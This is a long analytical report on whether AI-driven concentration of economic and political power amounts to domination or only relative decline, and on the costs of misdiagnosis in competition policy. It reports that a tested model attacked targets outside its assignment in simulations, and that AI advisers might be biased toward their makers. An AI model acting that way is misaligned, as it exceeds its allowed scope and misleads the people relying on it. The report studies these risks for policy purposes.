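# Choosing remedies for AI-driven power shifts when inequality may be mistaken for domination

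## What separates falling behind from being dominated?

Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) may make most people richer while a growing share of income and influence goes to the few companies and governments that control the technology. How serious that would be depends on whether everyone else merely falls behind or is dominated. People who merely fall behind live better than before and can still sue a company, change jobs or vote out a government. Political philosophers call people dominated when they are under the power of actors they cannot check.

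Falling behind and being dominated can look alike early on, but they call for different remedies. A remedy here means a law, policy or private commitment meant to correct a power shift or its effects. A tax on a company's profits may work well against unequal incomes but do nothing about the company's hold over officials.

### Relative and absolute loss

A group loses relative influence when others gain more than it does, and absolute influence when it can do less than before. In *On power and empowerment*, Felicia Pratto (2015) criticises social psychologists for measuring power mainly by comparing one party with another. She proposes an absolute standard that defines power as the possibility of meeting one's goals and measures it by well-being. By that standard, a household whose income and health improve has gained power, even if its rich neighbours gained much more.

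The comparison between parties still matters, because one person's power can be power over somebody else. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), which is about AI systems rather than companies seizing power, distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power-over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Higher pay and better medicine can increase a person's power-to in the same years that an employer or a government gains power over that person.

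*Relative decline* is the milder case, in which a group's share of income or influence falls but its rights, absolute living standard and power to contest decisions hold up. Rising incomes alone do not meet this definition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the similar phrase "relative disempowerment" more broadly, to include people who stay wealthy but lose economic influence, and citizens whose elections formally continue while protest and public consultation stop having any effect. Those citizens are not in relative decline, because they have lost the power to contest decisions.

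Income figures alone do little to distinguish falling behind from being dominated. Suppose that over some years one AI developer's share of a country's income rises from 1% to 8%, while median household income rises 20% after inflation. If total real income grows 30% and the number of households stays constant, the developer takes in about ten times what it did before and everyone else together has about 21% more. The median household's share of national income falls by one-thirteenth, because its income grew more slowly than the total.

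Nobody in the middle of this distribution is poorer, and the numbers don't show whether a citizen with a complaint against the developer would get a hearing. Pratto makes the general point that indicators of social inequality describe present conditions, whereas freedom of choice concerns possible futures.

### Domination without mistreatment

The best-known modern account of domination comes from Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). "Republican" here refers to the tradition of the Roman republic, not to a party. For Pettit, one agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (for example, by attaching a penalty), or misrepresenting it. Domination requires only the power to interfere in these ways more or less at will.

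Pettit's oldest example is the slave with a kindly master. The master never uses the whip and lets the slave do much as he likes, but the slave acts only by permission, which the master can withdraw whenever his mood changes. Pettit finds the same structure where the law allows an employer to fire staff at will. More recently, *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes a worker whose employer could dismiss them for speaking for or against the government, but lets them speak freely at election time. Pettit argues that the worker has latitude but not liberty, since their speech still depends on the employer's will.

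Critics reply that this only describes, in a roundabout way, how safe a person is from interference. If the master is reliably kind, the slave may be as safe from it as a free person. The standard answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is that improving the master's character and reducing his power can both make interference less likely, but only reducing his power makes the slave freer. If the critics are right, a well-run and well-meaning AI company poses little problem, and policy should aim to keep it well-meaning. On Pettit's view, the main complaint remains however good the company's character is.

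Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), puts more weight on dependence. People suffer domination, on his account, to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. They need not find it impossible to leave; it is enough that leaving would cost them unreasonably much. "Arbitrary" here does not mean random, since a slave who learns to predict his master is no freer for it. It means unchecked, and the theorists disagree about what counts as a check:

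- For Lovett, power stops being arbitrary when rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about reliably control it.
- In his later work Pettit requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly.
- *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) defends a view found in Pettit's early work, on which something must force the power-holder to track the interests of those under it.

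These tests can lead to different diagnoses. Suppose a company's software decides welfare claims under strict, published rules that neither the claimants nor their elected representatives can change. If the rules really bind the company, its power may count as domination under Pettit's test but not under Lovett's. From here on, this report uses a definition closer to Pettit's. *Domination* is being subject to another's power to interfere in one's life without an effective way to check or contest it, whether or not the other ever uses that power. The protection against it is *contestability*, the practical ability of those affected to find out about, challenge and overturn a decision.

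### Why unequal wealth is not yet domination

On this account, large differences in wealth can exist without anyone dominating anyone else. Pettit's benchmark is the "eyeball test", which says that people have the standing of free persons when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, or at least without any reason that comes from someone's power to interfere with them. Everyone may have the same secure right to travel even if only some can afford a chauffeur or a private plane. But Pettit expects that passing the test will require a high level of redistribution, and he wants some constraints on who controls the mass media.

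Inequality still matters to domination because it can remove a check on power. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, Callum Zavos MacRae sets out the reasoning: if two parties can hurt each other equally, each can restrain the other by threatening to retaliate. A household can't make that threat against a company with 8% of national income, so it has to rely on courts, regulators, competitors and votes.

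The philosopher Niko Kolodny rejects the idea that having less power than others is harmless so long as nobody can interfere with you. He objects to subordination, or being set beneath another person in a hierarchy, and counts lesser power and lesser status among its forms. According to Pettit, however, Kolodny also holds that such asymmetries are less bad, or not bad at all, when something tempers them, for example when people can easily escape them or they arise under egalitarian rules. A country with working courts and elections has much of this tempering, so the two philosophers would probably disagree less about relative decline than their theories suggest. They disagree more about companies. Kolodny thinks ranking an individual below a collective body is a category mistake, while Pettit holds that any body able to act on a common plan can dominate. Since much of the worry about AI concerns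 firms and states, Pettit's account fits it more directly.

### Two sequels to the same figures

In one possible future for the country where the developer's share rose from 1% to 8%, the courts hear suits against the developer, and it complies when it loses. Parliament taxes the company's profits and can raise the rate. Ministries buy some of their software from its competitors. Voters have removed one government that they thought was too close to the company. The developer has more influence than any household, and many people resent that, but they have suffered relative decline rather than domination.

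In the other sequel, the tax office, the benefits agency and the police all run on the developer's systems, and nobody has kept a replacement. Senior officials hope for jobs at the company or fear it will let a vital service lapse, so they avoid decisions it would dislike. The regulator shows its rulings to the company before issuing them. When a judge orders the company to change a practice, no agency enforces the order. So far the developer has cut off no service and punished no critic, and median real income is up by the same 20%.

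People in the country with dependent officials are in the position of the slave with the kindly master, and they may not know it. Pettit argues that people can be dominated without realizing it, but that the agent who dominates them must know that it has the power.

He also distinguishes domination, in which an existing agent can interfere at will, from the risk that some agent might come to have that power. The risk deserves concern in proportion to its probability. This distinction keeps the idea of domination from applying to every large company. The developer in the country with working courts might one day capture the officials too. Its critics there can rightly point to that danger, but they would be wrong to say that the company already dominates them.

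### From acquiring power to entrenching it

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched.

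Stead and Hobbs list uneven access to the best models, uneven access to computing hardware, and a developer making its systems widely available but capturing almost all of the economic benefit among the routes to acquiring power. The developer in the invented country is a mild version of the last case. Everyone else there has kept their rights and seen their incomes rise, so the sequel with working courts involves only the acquisition of power. Stead and Hobbs also write that severe economic inequality already disempowers people on a wide scale, so this inference holds for inequality that leaves living standards and rights intact, but not for inequality that deprives people of necessities.

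Stead and Hobbs's component of disempowerment fits less well with Pettit's account. They write that an actor must exercise its AI-derived power for harm to follow, while for Pettit domination begins when the actor has unchecked power over people, whether or not it uses that power. In the country with dependent officials, the developer has not yet acted against anyone. An observer who waited for it to do so would classify both sequels the same way, although in one of them the courts and the regulator no longer work as checks.

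*Entrenchment* is the point after which no one can realistically contest or reverse a concentration of power. It can come well after domination. In the country with dependent officials, parliament could still pay for a second set of systems if enough members dared to vote for them. It loses that chance when the last people who can run the tax office without the developer have left, or when the developer can replace any legislator who tries to vote that way. Stead and Hobbs describe several such mechanisms, including dependence on technology that has no remaining alternative, and loyal AI systems that let a leader do without generals, officials or a board.

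### How dispensable labour could turn one into the other

Another mechanism on their list, "human redundancy", could carry a country from relative decline into domination without any coup or conspiracy. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They contend that economies and states serve people partly because of deliberate controls such as votes and boycotts, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Labour has received around 60% of US national output for over a century, and workers who earn that income can strike, spend and pay tax. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose most of their wages and strikes would have little effect. The state would depend on taxes from AI profits, much as oil-rich "rentier" states depend on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens. Automating the police and army would remove the people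 who might refuse an order. People might remain comfortable throughout, on dividends or public payments, while officials and companies lost their reasons to listen to them.

The argument is theoretical, and it depends on AI replacing human thought across nearly all tasks, whereas earlier machines took over particular ones. The labour share's long stability is evidence that people found new work each time before. Kulveit and colleagues accept that history but argue that AI breaks the pattern. A harder question is whether courts and elections would survive if workers lost their economic leverage. Pettit's remedies are mostly legal and constitutional, and if such institutions can survive without that leverage, workers the economy no longer needs could still be free citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions depend in good part on the state's need for its people. Rentier states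 give that view some support, though they differ from an established democracy that automates its economy.

### The two ways to be wrong

A government that looks only at the developer's 8% may make one of two mistakes. A *false alarm* is mistaking relative decline for domination, as when ministers in the country with working courts seize the developer or break it up. *Missed domination* is mistaking emerging domination for relative decline, as when ministers in the country with dependent officials send every household a cheque and do nothing else. The harm from each mistake depends on how far a government can later undo it. Ministers cannot tell from the income statistics which mistake they risk making, because the statistics are identical in the two countries.

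## How well can anyone tell which of the two is under way?

The numbers a government can collect most easily fit both of the invented countries. To work out which one it resembles, it needs evidence of what happens when somebody challenges a powerful company, and that evidence takes longer to gather and is easier to hide.

### Figures that fit both diagnoses

Most people start with wealth. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's guide for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in December 2025, puts the combined wealth of the world's three richest men at around $1 trillion and says that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Passing that mark wouldn't show which of the two is under way, because a company could do so by selling something everyone wants and paying its taxes, or on the way to dominating people.

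The share of income that goes to workers is just as ambiguous. A sharp fall from the roughly 60% that American workers have long received would mean they had lost some bargaining strength. But a country could tax the owners of AI, pay everyone a dividend and keep its elections open while that share fell.

The state's income can mislead in a similar way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar drew a comparison with oil-rich states, where she put oil's share of state income at roughly 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has stayed democratic, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because it depends less on oil. If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, that would show that the tax office could still collect from them, but it would also give ministers a reason to avoid upsetting the companies.

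Spending on computing is concentrating quickly. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* that the four companies planned to invest about three-quarters more this year than last. Much of the money goes into data centres, whose owners may rent capacity to anyone or refuse it to a rival.

A lead in capability is also hard to interpret. In late September 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests (Artificial Analysis, September 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*). The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for a model that anyone can download (SiliconANGLE, September 2026, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). Gaps like this are normal in a competitive industry. They would be more worrying if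 the leader's AI began to speed up the leader's research, since the gap might then keep growing.

### Signals that separate them

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), offers a useful test, although its subject is AI systems taking over decisions. Handing decisions over does not by itself disempower people, provided they keep effective decision rights, can replace whoever or whatever now decides, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. The same test works for a company that runs a tax office. It directs attention to events like these:

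| What to look at | Relative decline | Emerging domination |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases the company loses | It pays, or changes its practice | It ignores the order and no agency enforces it |
| Taxes | The tax office collects what the law sets | Bills go unpaid, or officials quietly reduce them |
| Officials | They refuse the company and keep their careers | They avoid decisions the company would dislike |
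| Rivals | New suppliers enter and win customers | Newcomers cannot get chips, data or contracts |
| Critics | They speak and suffer no penalty | They lose work or services, or stop speaking |

A clean record may mean that a company respects the limits on its power, or that people are afraid to challenge it. In the country with dependent officials, the developer might never lose a case because nobody dares to bring one, and might never punish a critic because the critics have gone quiet. So the most informative cases are those in which a company badly wanted something, lost, and complied.

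Current evidence of this kind is patchy. 80,000 Hours estimates that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. Most people therefore already lack one important check, for reasons unrelated to AI. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that an official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An agency that can open such a case retains some independence. Whether the companies would obey a ruling against them is still unknown.

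Xiaomi's score is mild evidence that rivals can enter. No single index covers the other rows of the table, so an observer has to go through court files, tax audits and the later careers of officials one by one.

### Who gets the strongest models

Two decisions in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell inequality from domination. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software and also write the code to exploit them, which its earlier models had rarely managed. According to the essay *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, Anthropic kept the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to companies that Anthropic itself had identified as suppliers or maintainers of critical digital infrastructure. In September OpenAI similarly said it would give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, according to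 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026).

Prudence is an obvious explanation. A tool that helps a hospital's software supplier close a security hole would also help a criminal get through it, so letting defenders use the tool first gives them time. Evidence of the danger also comes from outside the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, through software they relied on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web (September 2026) reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

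But the same restriction lets a private company decide whose systems get the best protection. A bank or ministry left off the list may depend on the company's goodwill, much as the slave depends on the kindly master. 80,000 Hours warns that as capabilities become more dangerous, access to the best ones could become very limited, and that whoever has it will gain the most. It advises sharing capabilities widely when that is safe and, when it is not, sharing them with several trusted parties such as Congress and independent auditors.

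A careful company and a power-seeking one would both restrict such a model, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of either motive. How the company runs the restriction is better evidence. Published criteria, a route of appeal for those left out and wider access once the holes are closed would all suggest prudence. It would look worse if the company used the withheld model to compete with firms it had refused.

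Outside scrutiny is also evidence. Anthropic told Platformer that it had offered to help the US government evaluate Mythos, but it was unclear whether the government was taking up the offer (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). The British test is firmer evidence, because an outside body did examine the model. Still, a government that tests a model with the company's permission has a weaker check on the company than one with a legal right to test it.

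### Why a real concentration might go unnoticed

Hadshar's main worry about detection is secrecy. Outsiders may not know who has the best models or the most computing power, or what large companies and governments have agreed in private. Some of that secrecy would be deliberate, but some would be innocent, because a company may find it hard to describe what its systems can do without leaking sensitive details.

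Even people who saw some of the dealings might misread them. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she was unsure how easily anyone could tell ordinary corruption and collusion among business elites from a change in which they might lose power for good. Each deal might look like familiar lobbying. Friends in the inner circle could reassure powerful people outside it, or those people could make so much from their investments that they had little wish to object.

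The two are harder to tell apart if AI changes the economy faster than people can follow, because those with the best systems may be the only ones who understand what is going on. Everyone else would rely on AI advisers, whose advice might favour the company that built them, either because the company trained them that way or because nobody checked. Hadshar worries less about the general public than about journalists and judges, who act as checks on the powerful and may come to depend on such tools to keep up.

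She illustrates this in *Extreme power concentration* with an invented company, Apex AI, which supplies the AI systems for a government council. When the president proposes blocking the company's merger with a rival, economic models the council generated predict disaster, and he drops the idea. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger hear that it serves the national interest. Nobody breaks a court order or jails a critic, so most of the events in the table above do not happen.

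Voters may also be distracted by war, unemployment or the question of whether AI systems deserve rights. Those who live on public payments may vote for larger payments and overlook the checks that protect them. Elections could then continue undisturbed while a small group decided foreign policy and investment.

Hadshar presents these mechanisms as possibilities, and in her guide she calls interference with public understanding the least well-studied part of her argument. Her interviewer pointed out that people still get most of their news from established outlets and have proved harder to mislead than many feared. Hadshar accepts that AI could make fact-checking cheaper and leave the public better informed, but she worries about the gap between what ordinary people can find out and what the most powerful can.

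### The case that power stays distributed

Hadshar's guide also sets out the opposite case. AI may turn out less capable than its developers expect, particularly at persuading people or improving itself, in which case laggards would catch up with the leader. Competition could give everyone access to good models. People who hold power today, including voters and the media, have strong reasons to resist newcomers, and existing tax and competition law might be enough. Leaders would also hesitate to seize power using AI systems they feared might turn on them.

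*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a more thorough version of this argument. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades and under the control of people and organisations. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those usage figures are two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the history of electrification is now stronger evidence for the argument.

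If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed, courts and legislatures will have time to notice a growing concentration of power and respond. They still list such concentration, along with rising inequality and democratic backsliding, among the main risks of normal AI, and rank these well above the danger that an AI system escapes human control. They expect people and companies to cause the trouble by using AI for their own ends. They also fear that keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which might help contain a dangerous system, would increase market concentration.

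The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of AI. Its *Artificial Power* treats the problem as already here, describing AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving today, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the range seen in history. The two sides disagree about how likely concentration is partly because they have different degrees of it in mind.

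Hadshar thinks institutions could probably respond in time if change came at its usual speed, but she does not expect it to. According to the guide, today's powerful people would defend their position if they could tell what was going on. If they cannot tell, the strongest reason for expecting power to stay distributed becomes much weaker.

### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) quantified the danger in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

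The panel considered 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030. For each risk within their expertise, members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

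The average estimated probability of catastrophic harm from power centralisation was 18% if nothing changed (95% confidence interval about 12% to 25%) and 11% with pragmatic efforts. When all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

The 18% is not an estimate of how likely domination is, because the category's full name was "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and its definition included growing inequality as well as concentrated power. An expert could have given a high figure after foreseeing either severe relative decline or domination. The definition of "catastrophic" was also broad, and included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, and global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule. But an expert might not have counted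 domination by a benevolent company as catastrophic if incomes in the country were rising.

Saeri and colleagues also caution that their experts were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that some had put themselves forward. They also note that specialists in earlier research often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters did, and that their own experts disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The study is good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but it does not provide a probability to start from when diagnosing a particular country.

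### How far a signal should move an opinion

Suppose an observer starts with a 10% probability that domination is emerging. She then learns that a senior regulator has taken a job with the leading AI company soon after ruling in its favour. Suppose this happens in 60% of countries where domination is emerging and 20% of those where it is not. The numbers are invented.

Out of 1,000 countries, 100 would have emerging domination and 900 would not. The signal would appear in 60 of the 100 and 180 of the 900. Only 60 of the 240 countries with the signal would therefore have emerging domination, so seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 25%. Of the 760 countries without the signal, 40 would have emerging domination, so looking for the signal and not finding it lowers the probability to about 5%.

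This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(domination | signal) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.25

Suppose a dominating company can hide the signal half the time, perhaps by paying the regulator through a consultancy. The signal then appears in 30 of the 100 countries with a dominating company, and still in 180 of the others.

| | Probability if the signal appears | Probability if it does not |
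|---|---|---|
| Nobody hides it | 25% | about 5% |
| Dominating companies hide it half the time | about 14% | about 9% |

Hiding makes a signal less informative whether or not the observer finds it. Finding nothing hardly reassures her, and finding the signal alarms her less, because a larger share of the visible cases come from countries without domination. If companies hid the signal two-thirds of the time, it would be equally common in countries with and without domination, and she would learn nothing from it. Rules that force disclosure can therefore make a signal more informative without changing anything else.

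The starting probability matters at least as much, so two people can reason correctly from the same event and still disagree about what is happening. Someone who began at 1%, perhaps because she expected AI to spread slowly and institutions to adapt, would reach only about 3% after seeing the unhidden signal, while someone who began at 30% would reach 56%.

More evidence narrows such differences only if it is more likely under one diagnosis than the other. Two independent signals, each as strong as the regulator's job, would raise the observer's estimate from 10% to 50%. Two newspaper stories about the same regulator would raise it only to 25%, because they report a single signal. If restricted access to the strongest models were equally likely under both diagnoses, learning of it would leave her estimate at 10%, however many companies restricted access.

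Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust this exercise. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that nobody can justify probabilities of AI risk, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and that the resulting guesses often differ by factors of ten or more. This is a good reason not to treat the 25% as a measurement. The objection applies less to the comparison between the rows of the table, because companies that can hide evidence of domination will weaken the signal whatever the true numbers are. How useful a given change in probability is to a government depends on what the government would do differently and how much harm each mistake would cause.

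## What does each mistaken diagnosis cost, and can it be undone?

A government that acts against a company on a 25% probability of domination will usually be acting on a false alarm. It may still be right to act, depending on how much harm a false alarm and a missed case of domination would each do, and how long that harm would last.

### What a false alarm costs

If ministers in the country with working courts break up the developer that earns 8% of national income, the most obvious cost is lost output. A break-up that cut growth by a tenth would leave the median household about 18% better off instead of 20%.

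A remedy against concentration would also change other companies' plans, and could leave the market with fewer competitors. The law professor Barnett (2026) argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that partnerships with large cloud companies give small AI developers computing power they could not afford to build. Rules that discouraged such partnerships would keep some of those developers out of the market.

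Some remedies would do harm that no later government could reverse. If ministers made the developer give its strongest model to rivals, they would also spread hacking abilities like those that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026. Nobody could recall every copy if the model leaked, whereas a court can order the return of a seized factory.

A false alarm also reduces political trust. Voters who saw no domination might conclude that the ministers had invented it to punish a critic, and the ministers might refuse to admit the mistake. Padilla, in *The Psychology of Competition Agencies* (2025), argues that officials who see themselves as protectors of consumers can overestimate wrongdoing because changing their minds would damage their self-image or their agency's reputation. He works for an economic consultancy, but his conclusion does not simply favour business, because he thinks some excess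 suspicion may benefit consumers at the expense of companies that obey the law.

Citizens who lose trust in ministers after a false alarm respond less to a later, real one. Suppose citizens at first think ministers are three times as likely to issue a warning when domination is emerging as when it is not. A warning then raises their estimate of the chance that domination is emerging from 10% to 25%. If a false alarm persuades them that ministers give warnings too freely, they may think a warning is only one and a half times as likely when domination is emerging, and the next one will raise their estimate from 10% to only about 14%.

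### What missed domination costs

On Pettit's account, people in the country with dependent officials are already unfree, so failing to recognize their domination does harm at once. Someone who rejects that account can say the harm begins only when the developer first uses its power, perhaps by holding up a town's benefit payments until the mayor drops a complaint. If the developer gets away with this, it has little reason not to do it again.

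Many people would be harmed before any such abuse took place. Even without being threatened, an editor might drop a story about the developer, or a civil servant might recommend its software over a better product.

The mistake could also last until the domination was entrenched, especially if rival suppliers closed for lack of customers. Parliament might then recognise the mistake but be unable to correct it.

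Governments are also likely to discover a wrongful breakup sooner than domination they have overlooked. The company they broke up will sue ministers, publish its losses and fund their opponents, while people under a dominating company have reason to keep quiet. An important exception is that nobody can complain about the loss of a product that a false alarm deterred a company from inventing.

### Easterbrook's case for tolerating monopolies

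American lawyers have argued for four decades about a similar choice in antitrust, the US name for competition law. A court makes a "false positive" when it condemns conduct that did not harm competition, and a "false negative" when it allows conduct that did. These errors correspond only roughly to false alarms and missed domination, because an antitrust court asks whether a company has harmed competition, not whether it can interfere in people's lives unchecked.

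The most influential argument comes from Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, written when Frank Easterbrook was a law professor at Chicago, shortly before he became a federal judge. It runs as follows:

1. Every business arrangement involves some cooperation, and judges have no benchmark for the right amount. Companies often cannot say why their own successful methods work, while the rivals who lost out can easily describe their injuries. Courts will therefore make many mistakes.
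2. When a court wrongly forbids a useful practice, other companies that adopt it also risk punishment, because courts follow earlier rulings. The benefits may be lost for good.
3. When a court wrongly allows a harmful practice, the company raises its prices. High prices attract new competitors, who eventually bring them down.
4. Since wrong prohibitions persist and wrong permissions fade, courts should lean towards permission when in doubt.

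Easterbrook wrote that "monopoly is self-destructive", though he conceded that the correction might be slow and that antitrust was meant to speed it up. He also thought that enforcing the ban on plain price-fixing between rivals had done good.

The total cost of a mistaken diagnosis depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong prohibition costs $1 billion a year and courts take 30 years to lift it, while a wrongly permitted monopoly costs $3 billion a year and competitors end it after five. The prohibition costs $30 billion and the monopoly $15 billion. But if competitors took more than ten years to end the monopoly, it would cost more than the prohibition.

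### How long the errors last in practice

Easterbrook's critics mostly accept his method and dispute his facts. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, calls decision theory a neutral tool that conservatives have biased with mistaken assumptions. He cites a study of 81 international cartels (groups of companies that secretly agreed to limit competition) that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, and 28% lasted at least a decade. Antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would probably have lasted longer if left to the market.

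The study covers only detected cartels, and undetected ones may have lasted for less or more time. But Baker also points to examples that Easterbrook's defenders use, such as General Motors, IBM and Kodak. All of them eventually lost their dominance, though most such companies had kept it for decades.

Courts do correct themselves. In 1967 the US Supreme Court restricted manufacturers' control over their dealers, and it overruled that decision ten years later. Its 1911 ban on manufacturers setting retail prices lasted until 2007, which seems to support Easterbrook's claim that bad rulings outlast market power, but within a decade of the ban the Court had given companies a way round it. Baker finds Easterbrook's claim "hard to credit". His evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the two kinds of error often last about equally long. That is enough to reject a general presumption in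 favour of permission, but not to justify the opposite presumption.

The total cost also depends on how often courts make each mistake, as Devlin and Jacobs point out in *Antitrust Error* (2010). Even if a false positive always cost more than a false negative, false negatives could do more damage overall if there were ten for every false positive. Devlin and Jacobs add that a company forbidden to use its best method will adopt the next best, so society loses only the difference between them. In the earlier example, that might reduce the cost of the wrong prohibition from $1 billion a year to $200 million.

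Devlin and Jacobs use Microsoft as their example of a market that failed to correct itself. Microsoft held back the Netscape browser and the Java programming language because they threatened the dominance of Windows. The government won its case, but Windows still had no effective challenger when Devlin and Jacobs wrote, years after the ruling. They do not conclude that the government should always intervene. They want different rules for different kinds of conduct, distrust lawsuits brought by disappointed rivals, and criticise a Justice Department official for suggesting that her staff could reliably tell good conduct from bad.

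Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, disputes the economics behind Easterbrook's argument. He argues that when Easterbrook wrote, economists were already abandoning models in which competition nearly always prevails, and that later studies increasingly suggest American merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s. He also claims that the argument survives mainly because it serves companies that profit from weak enforcement. Even if that is true, it does not show that the argument is wrong.

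In *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021), Joshua Wright and Murat Mungan partly defend Easterbrook's assumption and argue that plaintiffs in monopoly cases should have to meet a higher standard of proof than "probably true." An article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2020) calls his general approach fundamentally sound but concedes that his view of the relative harms needs some adjustment.

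### Barnett's case against acting early on AI

Barnett applies a similar argument to AI. He compares regulators who investigate AI companies before any harm appears to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He argues that predictions about new technology are often wrong and that leading companies can fall quickly. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones. Google released Android in 2008, and by early 2012 it was the world's most widely used mobile operating system.

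His evidence on AI is more direct. Thirteen large technology companies invested in or bought AI businesses between July 2019 and December 2025, and their investments generally gave them no control. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was not exclusive. Companies such as Meta gave models away, which helped newcomers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 system partly on free models from Meta and Alibaba. No company was the only source of chips, cloud computing or models.

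This is good evidence that buyers had a choice at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence about chips and cloud computing, the most expensive parts of the industry, where Barnett himself finds higher entry costs and fewer competitors. In some of his historical examples, large companies replaced other large companies. Apple and Google displaced Nokia and then controlled the software on most of the world's phones.

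The larger difficulty is that Barnett is concerned with consumers. He holds that antitrust law exists to protect them, and he measures the results in prices, convenience and innovation. A company could do well on all of these while tax officials were afraid to audit it. Nokia's customers could switch to an iPhone, but people in the country with dependent officials cannot choose another tax office. Barnett's evidence therefore suggests that a false alarm is more likely when regulators look only at market share, but it is little help in judging a company with a hold over the state.

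### How entrenchment changes the answer

Easterbrook relies on new competitors to correct mistakes, while Baker and other critics think courts must often do it. Entrenchment can prevent both kinds of correction. Baker describes several companies that attacked newcomers who might have ended their dominance. The owners of the *Lorain Journal*, an Ohio newspaper, tried to keep a radio station out of the local market, and Visa and Mastercard stopped their member banks from issuing rival cards. Courts intervened in both cases, but in the country with dependent officials, no agency would enforce such a ruling.

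Even a small chance of entrenchment makes a large difference. Suppose that a false alarm and missed domination do the same harm each year, and that governments usually correct either mistake after ten years. Suppose also that missed domination has a one-in-ten chance of becoming entrenched and lasting 100 years. Its expected duration is then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 years,

compared with ten for the false alarm. On these numbers Easterbrook's conclusion reverses, because the error of permission lasts longer.

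The reversal holds only if the government can withdraw its remedy. A forced release of a dangerous model is as permanent as any monopoly, and ministers who seize a company may entrench themselves. A remedy that cannot be undone needs much stronger evidence than a temporary order or an audit.

The calculation is also open to abuse, because replacing 100 years with 1,000 can make almost any intervention look worthwhile. The probability of entrenchment needs as much scrutiny as its duration before a government uses these losses to set a threshold for acting.

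### A possible false alarm: JetBlue and Spirit

Merger cases offer a partial test, because authorities must predict a deal's effects and the public can later see some of what happened. In 2022 the airline JetBlue agreed to buy Spirit, a low-cost rival, for $3.8 billion. The US Justice Department sued, and in January 2024 Judge William Young blocked the merger, ruling that it would hurt travellers who depended on Spirit's low fares. The airlines abandoned the deal that March. Spirit filed for bankruptcy in November 2024, emerged in March 2025 and filed again that August.

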